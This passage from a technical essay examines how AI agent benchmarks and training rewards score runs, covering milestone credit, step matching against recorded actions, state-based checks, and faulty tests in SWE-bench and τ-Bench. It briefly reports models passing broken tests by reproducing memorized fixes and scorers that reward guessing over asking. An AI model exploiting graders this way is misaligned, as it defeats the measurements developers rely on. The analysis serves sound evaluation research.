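| Weight reduced to 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Milestones pay only on success | 0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Full milestone credit on success | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Rewarding each milestone only once makes no difference here, because no run collected the same milestone twice. That rule stops an agent from looping to collect the same reward again, but it doesn't change the total reward for reaching different milestones.

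Capping total milestone credit below the success reward guarantees that every success outscores every failure. If credit stops at 0.5, success by the annotated route and success by the alternative earn the same, but an agent reaches the cap at its third milestone and gets no signal from the other seven. If each milestone is worth 0.05 instead, all ten earn credit, but the alternative route earns less than the annotated one.

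Capping total milestone credit also doesn't ensure that the more reliable route earns more on average. In the meeting task, the route that succeeded 90% of the time earned less on average than the route that succeeded 60% of the time, even though total milestone credit was only 0.6.

Rewarding milestones only when the agent completes the task removes all credit from the failed run. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists a method of this kind for writing code, Posterior-GRPO, in which the reward for reasoning depends on how the program runs. On long agent tasks, this rule loses the main benefit of milestones, because a group of runs with no success provides no training signal. It also still gives the alternative route 1.2 less reward than the annotated one.

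Giving full milestone credit to every run that passes the outcome check helps valid alternative routes more. Both successful runs earn 3.0, and failed runs still get credit for partial progress. When every run in a group succeeds, their rewards are equal, so training no longer penalizes the run that took another route.

Failed attempts on the annotated route still collect more credit than failed attempts on an alternative. In the meeting task, the 60% route still averages 1.2 under this rule, but the 90% alternative now averages more, rising from 0.9 to 1.44. An alternative that earns nothing when it fails would need a success rate above 75% to average more than the annotated route. That threshold rises to about 87% with ten milestones and falls to about 73% with total credit scaled down to 0.5. These figures follow from the bound that Hu and colleagues derived for *Tev*. Using both remedies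 therefore works better than using either alone.

Giving full milestone credit on success makes errors in the outcome check more harmful, because a false pass now earns credit for every milestone as well. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues with doubled step rewards, the answer checker began wrongly passing long, repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

### How *TheAgentCompany* scores an incomplete run

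*TheAgentCompany* divides each task into checkpoints worth points. It reserves half the score for full completion:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0)

In a worked example, an agent moves unfinished work to a software team's next planning period and notifies the people responsible. It then fails to run a script and never writes the report. It earns 4 of 8 points, for a score of 0.25.

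The reserved half strongly rewards passing the last checkpoint, but the formula defines "full completion" as passing every checkpoint, which may not be the same as reaching the goal. If the outcome is added to the ten milestones as an eleventh checkpoint of equal value, the failed run scores 0.45 and the successful alternative scores 0.23. The alternative gets none of the reserved half because it skipped six checkpoints. It would outscore the failed run only if the outcome were worth more points than those six together. If the outcome were not a checkpoint, the failed run would score a perfect 1.0 and the alternative 0.2.

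A task in the benchmark shows how this could happen. The agent must collect project figures from Plane, a task-management program, and post a summary in a chat channel. Opening Plane's "Analytics" page earns 1 point, collecting the figures earns 3 and posting the summary earns 1. An agent that obtained the same figures another way and posted a correct summary would earn 4 of 5 points, but it would score 0.4 instead of 1 because it missed a one-point checkpoint. The instructions do tell the agent to go to that page, so one could argue that such an agent broke the task's rules.

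Xu and colleagues write in an appendix that when a sound result gets no credit because an evaluator misjudged an intermediate step, the scoring framework overrides the score and grants full credit. The formula has no term for this exception. The exception, as described, also concerns evaluator mistakes, so a run might still score 0.4 if the evaluator correctly reports that the agent never opened the page.

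Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, a partial reimplementation from 2026, keeps the rule that a run passes only if it passes every checkpoint. It also warns that many of the original scorers are faulty: some reject correct answers over small formatting differences, and others require results not mentioned in the task. It offers alternative scoring for these tasks.

The reimplementation reports pass or fail separately from checkpoint progress. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, likewise calculates partial completion but excludes it from the success rate. A combined score can hide a lack of progress on the goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model that Xu and colleagues tested, completed 30.3% of tasks and had an average score of 39.3%, which implies that its failed runs earned about 26% of the available points. If those runs had earned 50%, the average score would have been about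 8 points higher with no additional tasks completed.

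## Checks that compare the agent's actions with recorded actions

The checkpoints in *TheAgentCompany* test a run at a handful of points. A designer with an annotated route can also test every step by comparing the action the agent chooses with the one the annotator took. Researchers often evaluate phone and web agents this way because it requires only screenshots and a list of actions, not a working device. But the agent never carries out the task, so a step that differs from the annotator's counts against the agent even if it would have led to the goal.

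### Matching one step at a time

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for phone agents. Its dataset, HyperTrack, holds about 16,000 recorded tasks from more than 650 Chinese apps. At each step of a recording, the software gives the agent the task, the recorded screenshot and a history of the earlier recorded steps. The agent predicts one action. The software compares it with the annotator's action, then moves on to the next recorded screenshot even if the two differ.

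An exact match requires the right type of action and the right details. A click must land inside the box that the annotator drew around the target, a scroll must go in the recorded direction, and typed text must be identical to the recorded text. In the strictest version, a task counts as completed only if every step matches.

In the meeting example, the first recorded action is a tap on the calendar icon. An agent that chooses to open the mail app first to see who is coming fails that step. An agent that issues the calendar command also fails, and the software then prompts the agent for its next action on a calendar screen it didn't need to visit.

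The comparison rules vary, and some are too lenient. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) counts a click step as successful only if the click lands inside the target, but its measure of pointing accuracy accepts any click within 14% of the screen's width. On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide, that is about 150 pixels, so a click on a neighbouring button may count as accurate.

*Bel* (2026), a method for improving such agents without further training, documents a looser rule in the scoring script of *GUI-R1* (2025). The script accepts a point within 14% of the screen whether the agent clicks, hovers or declares the task finished there. In one test, it could not read any action in 2,345 of a model's answers, yet counted 486 of them as right because the point or the text was acceptable. It also skips recorded steps that have neither a click target nor an argument, such as going back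 or stopping, so the score doesn't measure whether an agent stops at the right time. Step matching can therefore reject a valid action and accept a wrong one in the same run.

### How rejections accumulate

Suppose an agent always chooses a valid action, and its choice matches the recorded one 90% of the time. It would complete every task on a real phone, but under step matching it would pass an eight-step task with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. The table shows such an agent's scores at other match rates and task lengths.

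| Match rate per step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 46% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 21% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 4% |

Multiplying like this assumes that rejections at different steps are independent, which overstates the damage in practice. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent built on GPT-4.1 that got 81.1% of its actions right, on tasks averaging 8.2 steps. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed about 18% of the tasks, but it completed 42.7%. Errors probably cluster in the harder tasks, and short tasks are easier to complete without an error.

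### Accepting several actions on each screen

*MobiBench* measures how many valid actions a single recording leaves out. Im and colleagues took 508 tasks in 66 apps from four existing datasets and kept each recorded route as the default. Two language models proposed further actions for each of the 4,173 screens. Then 27 non-expert annotators added missing actions and removed wrong ones, with three voting on each step. On average, a screen had 2.95 valid actions. To book a flight, for example, a user might tap "Search Flights", type a destination into the search bar or choose an "Explore Trips" shortcut.

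Im and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring one agent in four ways on 105 smartphone tasks from AndroidWorld. Three human judges read the full records of the agent's live runs to produce the reference figure.

| Scoring method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Human judges, live runs | 32.27% |
| AndroidWorld's own checks, live runs | 30.63% |
| Recorded screens, all listed actions accepted | 33.97% |
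| Recorded screens, one action accepted | 16.18% |

Single-route scoring understated the agent's success rate by 16.09 percentage points, or about half. It can also distort comparisons between agents. When the scoring accepted alternative actions, GPT-4.1 completed 42.7% of tasks in the full dataset and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini completed 32.7%, each with its best set-up. When the scoring accepted only one action per step, the figures were 27.4% and 23.0%, so GPT-4.1's lead shrank from 10 points to about 4.

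Im and colleagues also say that a single recording has up to a 66% chance of penalizing a valid action. This figure, 1 − 1/2.95, assumes that the agent chooses evenly among the valid actions. Agents are more likely to favour the obvious ones, as are the people who record the routes, so the real chance is probably lower. An agent that was always right but matched the recording only 34% of the time would pass an eight-step task about 0.02% of the time, whereas the agent in the table passed 16% of its tasks. If rejections were independent, a match rate of about 93% would halve the success rate over 9.4 steps, the average for these tasks, which is enough to explain the 16-point gap.

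Recording every valid route would avoid the problem, but the number of routes multiplies with each choice. Im and colleagues estimate that annotators would have to visit about 6,533 pages to cover the AndroidWorld tasks this way, compared with 991 for their method. Their method needs fewer pages because it counts any listed action as correct, then shows the next screen of the default route and rewrites the history as if the agent had taken the default action. Another approach merges several recorded routes into a graph, but it takes a lot of annotation.

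Suppose the default action is "Search Flights" and the agent chooses "Explore Trips". The agent gets credit, but the next screen shows the result of tapping "Search Flights", so the test doesn't measure whether the agent could have found a flight through "Explore Trips". Annotators tend to record the shortest route, so at every step the test puts an agent that chose a longer route back on an easier one.

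This scheme handles the calendar command badly. Even if annotators listed it as a valid first action, the next recorded screen would still show the meeting at its old time, and the agent would have to move it again. The scheme also can't test whether an agent recovers from mistakes, because one wrong action fails the whole task. Nor can the scheme include a pop-up or crash that isn't in the recording.

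Im and colleagues report 94.72% agreement with the human judges. That figure matches the relative gap between the two overall scores, 33.97% and 32.27%, so it doesn't show that the methods agreed about which runs succeeded. They disagreed on the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, where the agent scored 47.9% on the recorded screens but 17.4% with the judges. Even single-route scoring, at 29.2%, was above the judges' score on those tasks. On the other tasks, the agent scored slightly lower on *MobiBench* than with the judges, so the errors largely cancelled out. Accepting alternatives removes most of the bias in the average, but a recorded screen still poorly predicts what happens after an unusual choice.

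An agent's score can depend as much on which steps are counted as on which actions are accepted. GUI-Owl, an agent with 7 billion parameters, completed none of the *MobiBench* tasks. When Im and colleagues ignored the steps of opening the app and declaring the task finished, it completed 36.2%. They suggest that training data contain too few examples of these steps, since each occurs only once per task. Some rejections may also be unfair. Qu and colleagues point out that certain models have no "open app" action, and they exclude that step from two of their benchmarks. Such a model might open the app by tapping its icon, and the check would reject the tap because it doesn't match the recorded "open app" action.

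### Which departures change the result

Step matching weights every action equally, although some actions change data and others only read it. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether departing from the recorded actions is equally harmful for both kinds. It used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers by calling tools. Cancelling a booking or issuing a refund changes data, for example, while looking up a customer's details only reads it.

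For each run, the researchers counted the calls of each kind and calculated the difference between these counts and those in a successful reference run. They then estimated how much each unit of difference multiplied the odds of success.

| Model | Airline, calls that change data | Airline, read-only calls | Shop, calls that change data | Shop, read-only calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
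| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

A factor of 1 means no effect. For an agent with an 80% chance of success, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.13 reduces the chance to about 34%, while multiplying them by 0.96 leaves it at 79%. Three of the six read-only estimates were too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect.

The analysis compares only the number of calls, so an agent that refunds the wrong order instead of the right one shows no difference from the reference. The pattern is also partly a product of the benchmark, because success in τ-Bench depends largely on the final contents of the database, and an extra cancellation makes those contents wrong almost by definition. But this also makes the small effect of read-only calls informative, because an agent can search more or less than the reference did and still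 leave the database as the customer wanted it.

In these runs, only 14–18% of steps changed data. If a grader matches every step, about five in six of its comparisons would therefore be on actions where a departure matters little. Suppose a run has twelve calls, two of which change data, and a valid agent matches each recorded call 90% of the time. A grader that requires all twelve calls to match would pass the agent 28% of the time, while one that checks only the two that change data would pass it 81% of the time. The second grader could pass an agent that skipped a lookup the rules require, so any such step would need a separate test.

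Comparing only the calls that change data does not remove errors and omissions in the recording. Cuadron and colleagues audited τ-Bench and estimate that faults had capped scores at about 70% in the airline tasks and 92% in the shop tasks. In one airline task, a new booking with no checked bags matched the reference, but the same booking with three free bags did not, although both complied with the instructions. In another, the reference included two flight searches and a calculation unrelated to the customer's request. An agent that did only what the customer wanted would have failed a step-by-step comparison with that reference three times before reaching the one call the request required.

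### Matching as a training reward

In training, developers turn each match into a reward. They take a recorded screen, have the model propose a group of actions, score each one against the recorded action and apply GRPO to the scores. *UI-R1* (2025) gives 1 for the right type of action, with a separate reward for a click inside the target's box. *GUI-R1* adds a reward for typed text and combines the parts as follows:

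accuracy reward = action-type reward + click-point reward + text reward

total reward = α × format reward + β × accuracy reward

The agent earns the format reward when the software can read its answer, and α and β are weights. Later systems make the comparison less strict. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes partial credit for text that shares words with the recorded text and for clicks that narrowly miss. This helps an agent that narrowly misses the recorded target, but not one that aims at a different valid target elsewhere on the screen.

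Matching the agent's action to a recorded one is a fair test for an instruction such as "click the confirm button", which usually has one right action. *UI-R1* designed its click reward around errors on instructions of this kind. If the instruction is to buy a textbook, the first screen may offer several good actions, but only the recorded one earns the reward.

Qu and colleagues use a simple version of the reward, with 1 point for the right type of action and another point if the details are also right. Suppose a model proposes four actions on the first screen of the meeting task, where the annotator tapped the calendar icon. The group-relative advantages are as follows.

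| Proposed action | Useful for the task | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap the calendar icon | yes | 2 | +0.90 |
| Tap the calendar icon | yes | 2 | +0.90 |
| Tap the camera icon | no | 1 | −0.30 |
| Issue the calendar command | yes | 0 | −1.51 |

The camera tap is useless, but it scores better than a command that would have finished the job because it matches the recorded type of action. Giving credit for this match helps the agent learn the recorded route, but it also worsens the bias against other types of action. The training data don't include outcomes, so nothing offsets the penalty for choosing a different type of action.

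*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem partial verifiability. An action that matches the recording is known to be good, but one that doesn't match may also be good. The paper proposes two remedies within GRPO. The first is KL regularization, a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which many recent training methods leave out. It limits how far training can suppress a valid action just because the recording lacks it. The second remedy gives less weight to negative updates that are likely to be unreliable. Neither remedy rewards valid actions that are missing from the recording, so training still doesn't encourage the agent to use them more.

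Recorded actions also exist only for the recorded route. When an agent acting on its own reaches a screen the annotator never saw, there is no recorded action to compare with its own. *PRO-CUA* (2026) replaces matching with a learned model that judges each step, because matching requires a recorded action.

### Similarity to a reference patch

In software engineering, the recorded solution is often a patch, the set of changes that a programmer made to fix a fault. *SWE-RL* (2025) trains a model to write patches and rewards it for how closely the text resembles the programmer's:

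reward = sequence similarity (model's patch, reference patch), from 0 to 1

When *SWE-RL* replaced the graded score with 1 for an identical patch and 0 for anything else, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, and the model repaired code less well. Exact matches are rare because there are many ways to write a fix. They are also rare for long sequences of screen actions, although each individual action is easier to match.

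Scoring by similarity gives partial credit to a patch that differs from the reference, but a patch that works can get less credit than one that doesn't. Suppose the reference contains the line `if count > 0:`, where `count` is a whole number. The line `if count >= 1:` does the same thing, and `if count < 0:` does nearly the opposite. One standard measure of similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both lines. By this measure, the correct alternative scores 0.89 and the wrong line scores 0.92.

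The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists using similarity instead of running the code as a recurring failure in this field. When tests take few resources to run, it recommends them as the main reward, supplemented by similarity if the test results are too sparse to learn from. But tests need a working copy of the software, while *SWE-RL* needs only the text of past patches.

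Comparing patches by meaning can reduce the problem without running any code. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained models to repair code using two different rewards. One measured how much text the model's patch shared with the reference patch, and the other used a language model to judge whether the two were similar in meaning. The second gave better results. Text similarity was unreliable below 0.5, where many patches that fix the fault in a different way would probably score. The language model still compares each patch with a single reference, so a sound fix based on a different idea could also score low.

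### Results on live tasks

Training that includes rewards for matching recorded actions can improve agents on live tasks. Yang and colleagues trained their agents entirely on recordings, then tested them on working phones and websites. On AndroidWorld, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored 15.6 percentage points higher than the model it started from, and the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 12.2 points higher. On WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of web tasks, the gains were 12.5 and 11.3 points. The training also included imitation of 81,000 recorded steps with written reasoning, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the matching reward.

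The gains may not last as training continues. As the agents in the *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* learned from matching rewards, the share of individual steps they got right rose steadily on phone and web benchmarks, but the share of whole tasks they completed peaked and then fell. A developer who watched only the matching score would have kept training past the best point. Ant Group says the decline happened because rewards for single actions don't teach an agent to combine them into a complete run. Discouraging valid alternative actions could have the same effect, and so could teaching habits that work only on recorded screens. The results don't show which of these caused the decline.

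Ant Group responded by adding a stage in which the agent acts on live devices and earns reward for whole runs. The finished 30-billion-parameter system completed 77.6% of AndroidWorld tasks. Its training also included a large earlier stage on interface data and a final merge of several models, so the result doesn't measure how much better the live reward was.

Step-matching scores can predict live performance more closely if the agent sees a more realistic history. Qu and colleagues kept the agent's own reasoning in the history whenever its action matched the recording, and used the annotator's step otherwise. Across six models, this score tracked success on AndroidWorld better than ordinary step matching did. Six models is a small sample, and the method still returns the agent to the recorded route after every departure. Qu and colleagues don't regard it as a substitute for live tests.

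None of these experiments compares matching rewards with outcome reward by training otherwise identical agents and testing them on live tasks. The nearest comparison uses a different kind of step reward. For *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) had people label 52,000 actions as helping or hindering the task, then trained a model to predict those labels. The agent completed 32.8% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks before training, 37.0% after training with outcome reward and 40.5% after training with that model's step rewards. The difference between the two kinds of training is about four tasks.

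That result favours feedback on each step, but it doesn't support matching actions against a recording. The people who labelled the actions judged whether each one would help, so they could approve an action that no annotator had recorded. The accuracy of the labels also mattered. Chen and colleagues trained other judges and used them to choose among the untrained agent's proposed actions. With a judge trained on human labels, which were 98% accurate in a spot check, the agent completed 36.2% of tasks. With one trained on GPT-4o's labels, which were 86% accurate under a basic prompt, it completed 33.6%, less than a point more than with no judge. Matching against a recording also produces inaccurate labels when every valid alternative is marked as a mistake.

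## Checks that look at the state of the environment

A state-based check reads part of the environment when the run ends, such as a database, a folder or the list of installed apps, and compares it with a target. Unlike step matching, it doesn't compare actions. Two runs that leave the same data behind get the same verdict, so a route can pass even if nobody thought of it in advance.

### Where the target comes from

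A designer can write the target state as a list of conditions, such as "the event starts on Thursday at 15:00", or carry out the annotated route in a copy of the environment and use the resulting state as the target. The second method takes less thought, but its target also includes details specific to that route.

In the meeting example, the annotated route leaves an email in the user's sent folder, while the calendar command leaves calendar notices. The table shows the results of three checks on these two runs and on a careless run that moves the meeting by the annotated route and tells everyone, but deletes another event.

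| Check on the final state | Annotated route | Calendar command | Careless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting moved and attendees notified | pass | pass | pass |
| Whole database matches the one the annotated route left | pass | fail | fail |
| Meeting moved, attendees notified, nothing else changed | pass | pass | fail |

Checking only the meeting misses the deleted event. Comparing the whole database catches the deletion but wrongly rejects the run that used the calendar command. The last check classifies all three runs correctly, but the designer has to decide which changes a valid run may make.

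AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo, and grades agents using conditions that people wrote by hand. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks, and the agent does each one by writing code, on average about 50 lines that make 9.8 calls to the apps. The grader checks the final database against several assertions that must all hold if the agent did the task correctly. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) note in *CAREFUL-Bench* that these tests also catch unintended changes, as in the last row of the table. Comparing the agent's program with a recorded one would reject almost every program, because two programmers would rarely write the same 50 lines.

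### The Berkeley leaderboard's two checks

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used test of how well models call functions. Its multi-turn part has 800 conversations in which a scripted user makes a series of requests and the agent carries them out in simulated services, such as a file system, a travel agency and a trading account. Each turn comes with reference calls.

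Kovalenko and Redchych read the scoring code. After each user turn, the code runs the reference calls on a second copy of the services and applies two checks. The public data in both copies must be identical, and every result the reference calls returned must also appear, in any order, among the results the agent has received so far.

The data comparison leaves out private details, such as the agent's current folder. An agent can therefore work from a different folder than the reference did and still pass. It can also end up in the wrong folder without failing, unless a later call exposes the mistake.

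The check on results covers calls that only read data, which a comparison of the final data can't detect. In the basic category, 532 of the 1,142 reference calls are of this kind. But the check also makes passing depend partly on the annotated route. Suppose the reference moves a file, while the agent copies it and deletes the original. The files end up identical, but if the functions return different confirmation messages, the reference's message never appears among the agent's results and the turn fails.

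Another rule fails any turn in which the reference makes a call and the agent makes none. An agent that looks up a price in one turn and remembers it in the next would fail for not looking it up again. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, list several ways an agent can meet the user's request and still fail the conversation, including a different sequence of calls, a value in another notation, and work finished a turn early. The last is debatable, because an agent that acts a turn early may be doing something the user hasn't asked for yet.

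Liu and Han also cite an audit by Bhat and colleagues (2026) of four tool-calling leaderboards, including this one. The scorers disagreed with human reviewers 18.5% of the time, with disagreements concentrated in brittle state comparisons and mislabelled items.

### Essential states on a phone

A test designer often can't read a phone app's database, but software can read the screen. *LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind, with 496 tasks in 57 Android apps. An annotator records the simplest way to do a task, then marks the "essential states" that a run must reach. If the task is to open Microsoft Excel, installing it if necessary, and go to the login page, the essential states are that Excel is open and the login page is showing. Installing Excel isn't an essential state, because some phones already have it. If the task is to empty a shopping cart, the essential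 state is a cart page with the text "Your cart is empty".

The agent works on a live phone or emulator, and the software then searches the record of the run for the essential states. In 441 of the 496 tasks, these states all appear on a single screen, usually the final one, so most of the checks are close to outcome checks.

Zhang and colleagues ran four agents and had people judge every run. LlamaTouch agreed with the judges on 94.9% of runs, and action matching, which compares the agent's actions with the recording, agreed on 93.9%. The two figures are close because only about 6% of the runs succeeded, so a check that rejected every run would have scored about 94%. The methods differed much more on the successful runs. LlamaTouch identified 79% of them, while action matching identified none. A more lenient version of action matching, which allowed extra actions between the recorded ones,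 identified one.

The published percentages also imply how many failed runs LlamaTouch passed.

| Agent | Successes according to people | Successes LlamaTouch recognized | Failures LlamaTouch passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoUI | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| AutoDroid | 69 | 51 | 22 |
| AppAgent | 33 | 31 | 23 |
| CoCo-Agent | 10 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 121 | 96 | 75 |

LlamaTouch passed only about 4% of the failed runs, but failures were so common that 75 of its 171 passes, or 44%, were wrong. If the agent had succeeded half the time, the same error rates would have made only about 5% of passes wrong. If a developer used such a check as a training reward, false passes would make up the largest share of rewarded runs early in training, when successes are rarest.

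### States that only one route reaches

Annotators pick essential states from a recording, so they can pick states that aren't part of other routes, such as "mail app opened". Zhang and colleagues give the example of deleting YouTube through the Google Play Store. The recording shows someone opening YouTube's page and tapping "Uninstall", and an annotator might mark that tap as essential. If the phone doesn't have YouTube, there is no "Uninstall" button, and an agent that correctly finds nothing to delete fails the check. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts review the annotations and marking essential states for several routes.

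A simpler fix for this task is to check that YouTube is not installed, which is true at the end of every successful run. LlamaTouch can do this through the phone's operating system, but only ten of its 1,379 essential states use this kind of check. About 86% require a particular element on the screen or a particular page of an app, and another 7% are actions, such as clicking a certain button.

Checking screen states is less of a problem when the agent can act only through the screen. Every LlamaTouch agent taps, types and swipes, so it will usually visit the cart page to empty a cart. If a developer later gives the agent scripted access to the store, the agent can empty the cart without displaying that page. The cart page then becomes a milestone that only some routes pass, even though the task and the check are the same as before.

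A screen can also show the right thing when the underlying data are wrong. According to Anthropic, the web benchmark WebArena checks URLs and page contents to confirm that the agent navigated correctly, and on tasks that change the site's stored data, it checks that data too. This confirms that the agent placed an order, not just that a confirmation page appeared.

### Details the task never stated

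A check on the final result can still require something that only the annotator knew. Anthropic reports a case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work at the command line. The agent must write a script, and the instructions don't specify where to save it. The tests check only one path, so an agent that saves a working script anywhere else fails.

The path is part of the state of the file system and doesn't depend on how the agent wrote the script. It still comes from the annotated route, because the person who wrote the solution had to save the script somewhere and the tests look for it there. Stating the path in the instructions or having the tests search for the script would fix the task.

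Anthropic recommends that the task description make clear everything the grader checks, and that two experts be able to reach the same verdict independently. It also recommends writing a reference solution that passes all the graders, to prove the task is solvable. But a reference solution would not expose the Terminal-Bench fault, because its author would naturally save the script where the tests look for it. To find out whether a check is tied to one route, the designer needs a correct solution from someone who hasn't seen the tests.

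Sometimes the check contradicts the instructions. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. According to Anthropic, this penalized models that followed the instructions and favoured models that ignored the stated goal. A training reward with the same mistake would teach an agent to ignore such goals.

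### Tests written for one solution

Tests are a natural state-based check for software engineering. The grader applies the agent's patch to the code and runs tests on the result, so in principle any patch that fixes the fault can pass. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects, works this way. The agent does not see the tests for its task. Some of them fail until the fault is fixed, and the others must keep passing afterwards.

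The tests come from the same change to the project as the programmer's own fix, and some work only with that fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them.

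| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests cover features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faults | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, the programmer's fix for the code-checking tool pylint added a function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't mention that name, but the tests import it, so a working fix without a function of that name fails before the tests check its behavior. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three faults and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

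These shares don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed. Still, the 49 tasks with tests tied to one implementation are about a tenth of all 500, and some of the tasks that o3 solved reliably may have the same fault.

A model can pass such a test if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had marked almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Tests tied to one implementation can therefore favour a model that has memorized the recorded solution over one that works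 out its own.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. Software agents investigated these, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

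For some of the faulty tasks, the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark in this group, compared with 4.1% in the other review. That leaves roughly 170 to 180 tasks whose main fault was an overly strict test, a description that left out a requirement, or a misleading description, any of which can cause a correct solution to fail. That total is also the upper limit on the number of tasks whose main fault was a test tied to one implementation.

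The best models reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, that score includes passes on at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes were probably incomplete fixes that the tests didn't catch, and others may have been lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

OpenAI says the tests are strict because programmers write them for a pull request, a proposed change to a project, to confirm that particular change, not to define what every correct solution must do. Using these tests as a training reward avoids the faults of text similarity, but an agent can still earn nothing for a working repair if it chooses a different function name.

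### Wrong answer keys

When the target comes from a reference run, any mistake in that run becomes part of the target. τ-Bench, for example, takes its target database from a set of reference calls. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, an agent leaderboard page, lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems with grading or specification, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. HAL also offers a version with only the other 26 tasks.

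A known problem doesn't always make a task impossible to pass. The 26 sound tasks are worth 52% of the score, and one agent on the leaderboard scored 58.8%, so it must have passed some of the faulty ones. This fits the cap of about 70% that Cuadron and colleagues estimated. On the Berkeley leaderboard, Liu and Han confirmed 31 faulty answer keys by hand.

In training, a wrong reference does more harm than a missing signal. Suppose the reference books the wrong fare, three runs book the fare the customer asked for, and one run makes the same mistake as the reference. Only the mistaken run gets a positive advantage, so the agent learns to repeat the annotator's error.

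### Access, upkeep and steps that leave no trace

A state-based check needs a way to read the state. LlamaTouch depends on Android's text description of each screen, so it can't handle apps that display web pages without exposing this description. Im and colleagues point out that reliable checks on a live app often require changing the app's code and knowing in detail how it works. An update that moves a page or changes a workflow can also break a check without warning. They say that most live phone benchmarks therefore use a small number of open-source or tightly controlled apps.

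Some steps leave no trace in the final state, so a state check misses them. An agent that deletes a file and then recreates it leaves the same data as one that never touched it, and an agent that guesses an account balance leaves the same data as one that looks it up. To measure how often this mattered, Kovalenko and Redchych replayed the runs of 11 open models on the Berkeley leaderboard and counted the calls that the state check had missed. When they treated any deletion, payment, message or other destructive call beyond those in the reference as a failure, the leading model's score fell by 14.5 percentage points, but the ranking of the models barely changed.

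The stricter score also has a weakness, because it takes the number of destructive calls a task needs from the reference. It counts overwriting a file as destructive. If the reference writes a file once, an agent that saves a draft and then overwrites it with the final version fails, even if the user wanted only the final version.

Asking the user a question also leaves the data unchanged. In two of the four categories of the Berkeley test, one turn lacks a value or function that the agent needs, and the agent is supposed to ask for it under the benchmark's definition of the task. Liu and Han found that the scorer skips this turn. The agent gains nothing by asking once, and it fails if it asks again on the next turn instead of making a call, because the scripted user never answers.

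To measure the decision itself, they paired 223 of these turns with versions in which nothing was missing, then counted how often each model acted when it had what it needed and held back when it didn't. GPT-5.4 was the best of seven models by this measure, at 80.7%, but came sixth on the official score for the same tasks. When they added a line telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, but its decisions did not detectably improve. An agent trained on the official score would have an incentive to guess, and no check on the final data would correct that.

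### Grading results or paths

Anthropic advises developers to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took. It also recommends partial credit on tasks with several parts. In its example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't complete the refund is better than one that fails immediately. The two recommendations don't conflict as long as every valid run includes each part.

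The same guide shows how easily a grader can end up requiring a particular path. Its sketch of a test for a security repair runs the repaired code but also requires the agent to call particular tools to read a file, edit a file and run the tests. An agent that made the same repair with a shell command would fail the requirement to use the editing tool. Anthropic says that the sketch includes every type of grader for illustration, and that in practice most coding evaluations rely on unit tests and a review of code quality.

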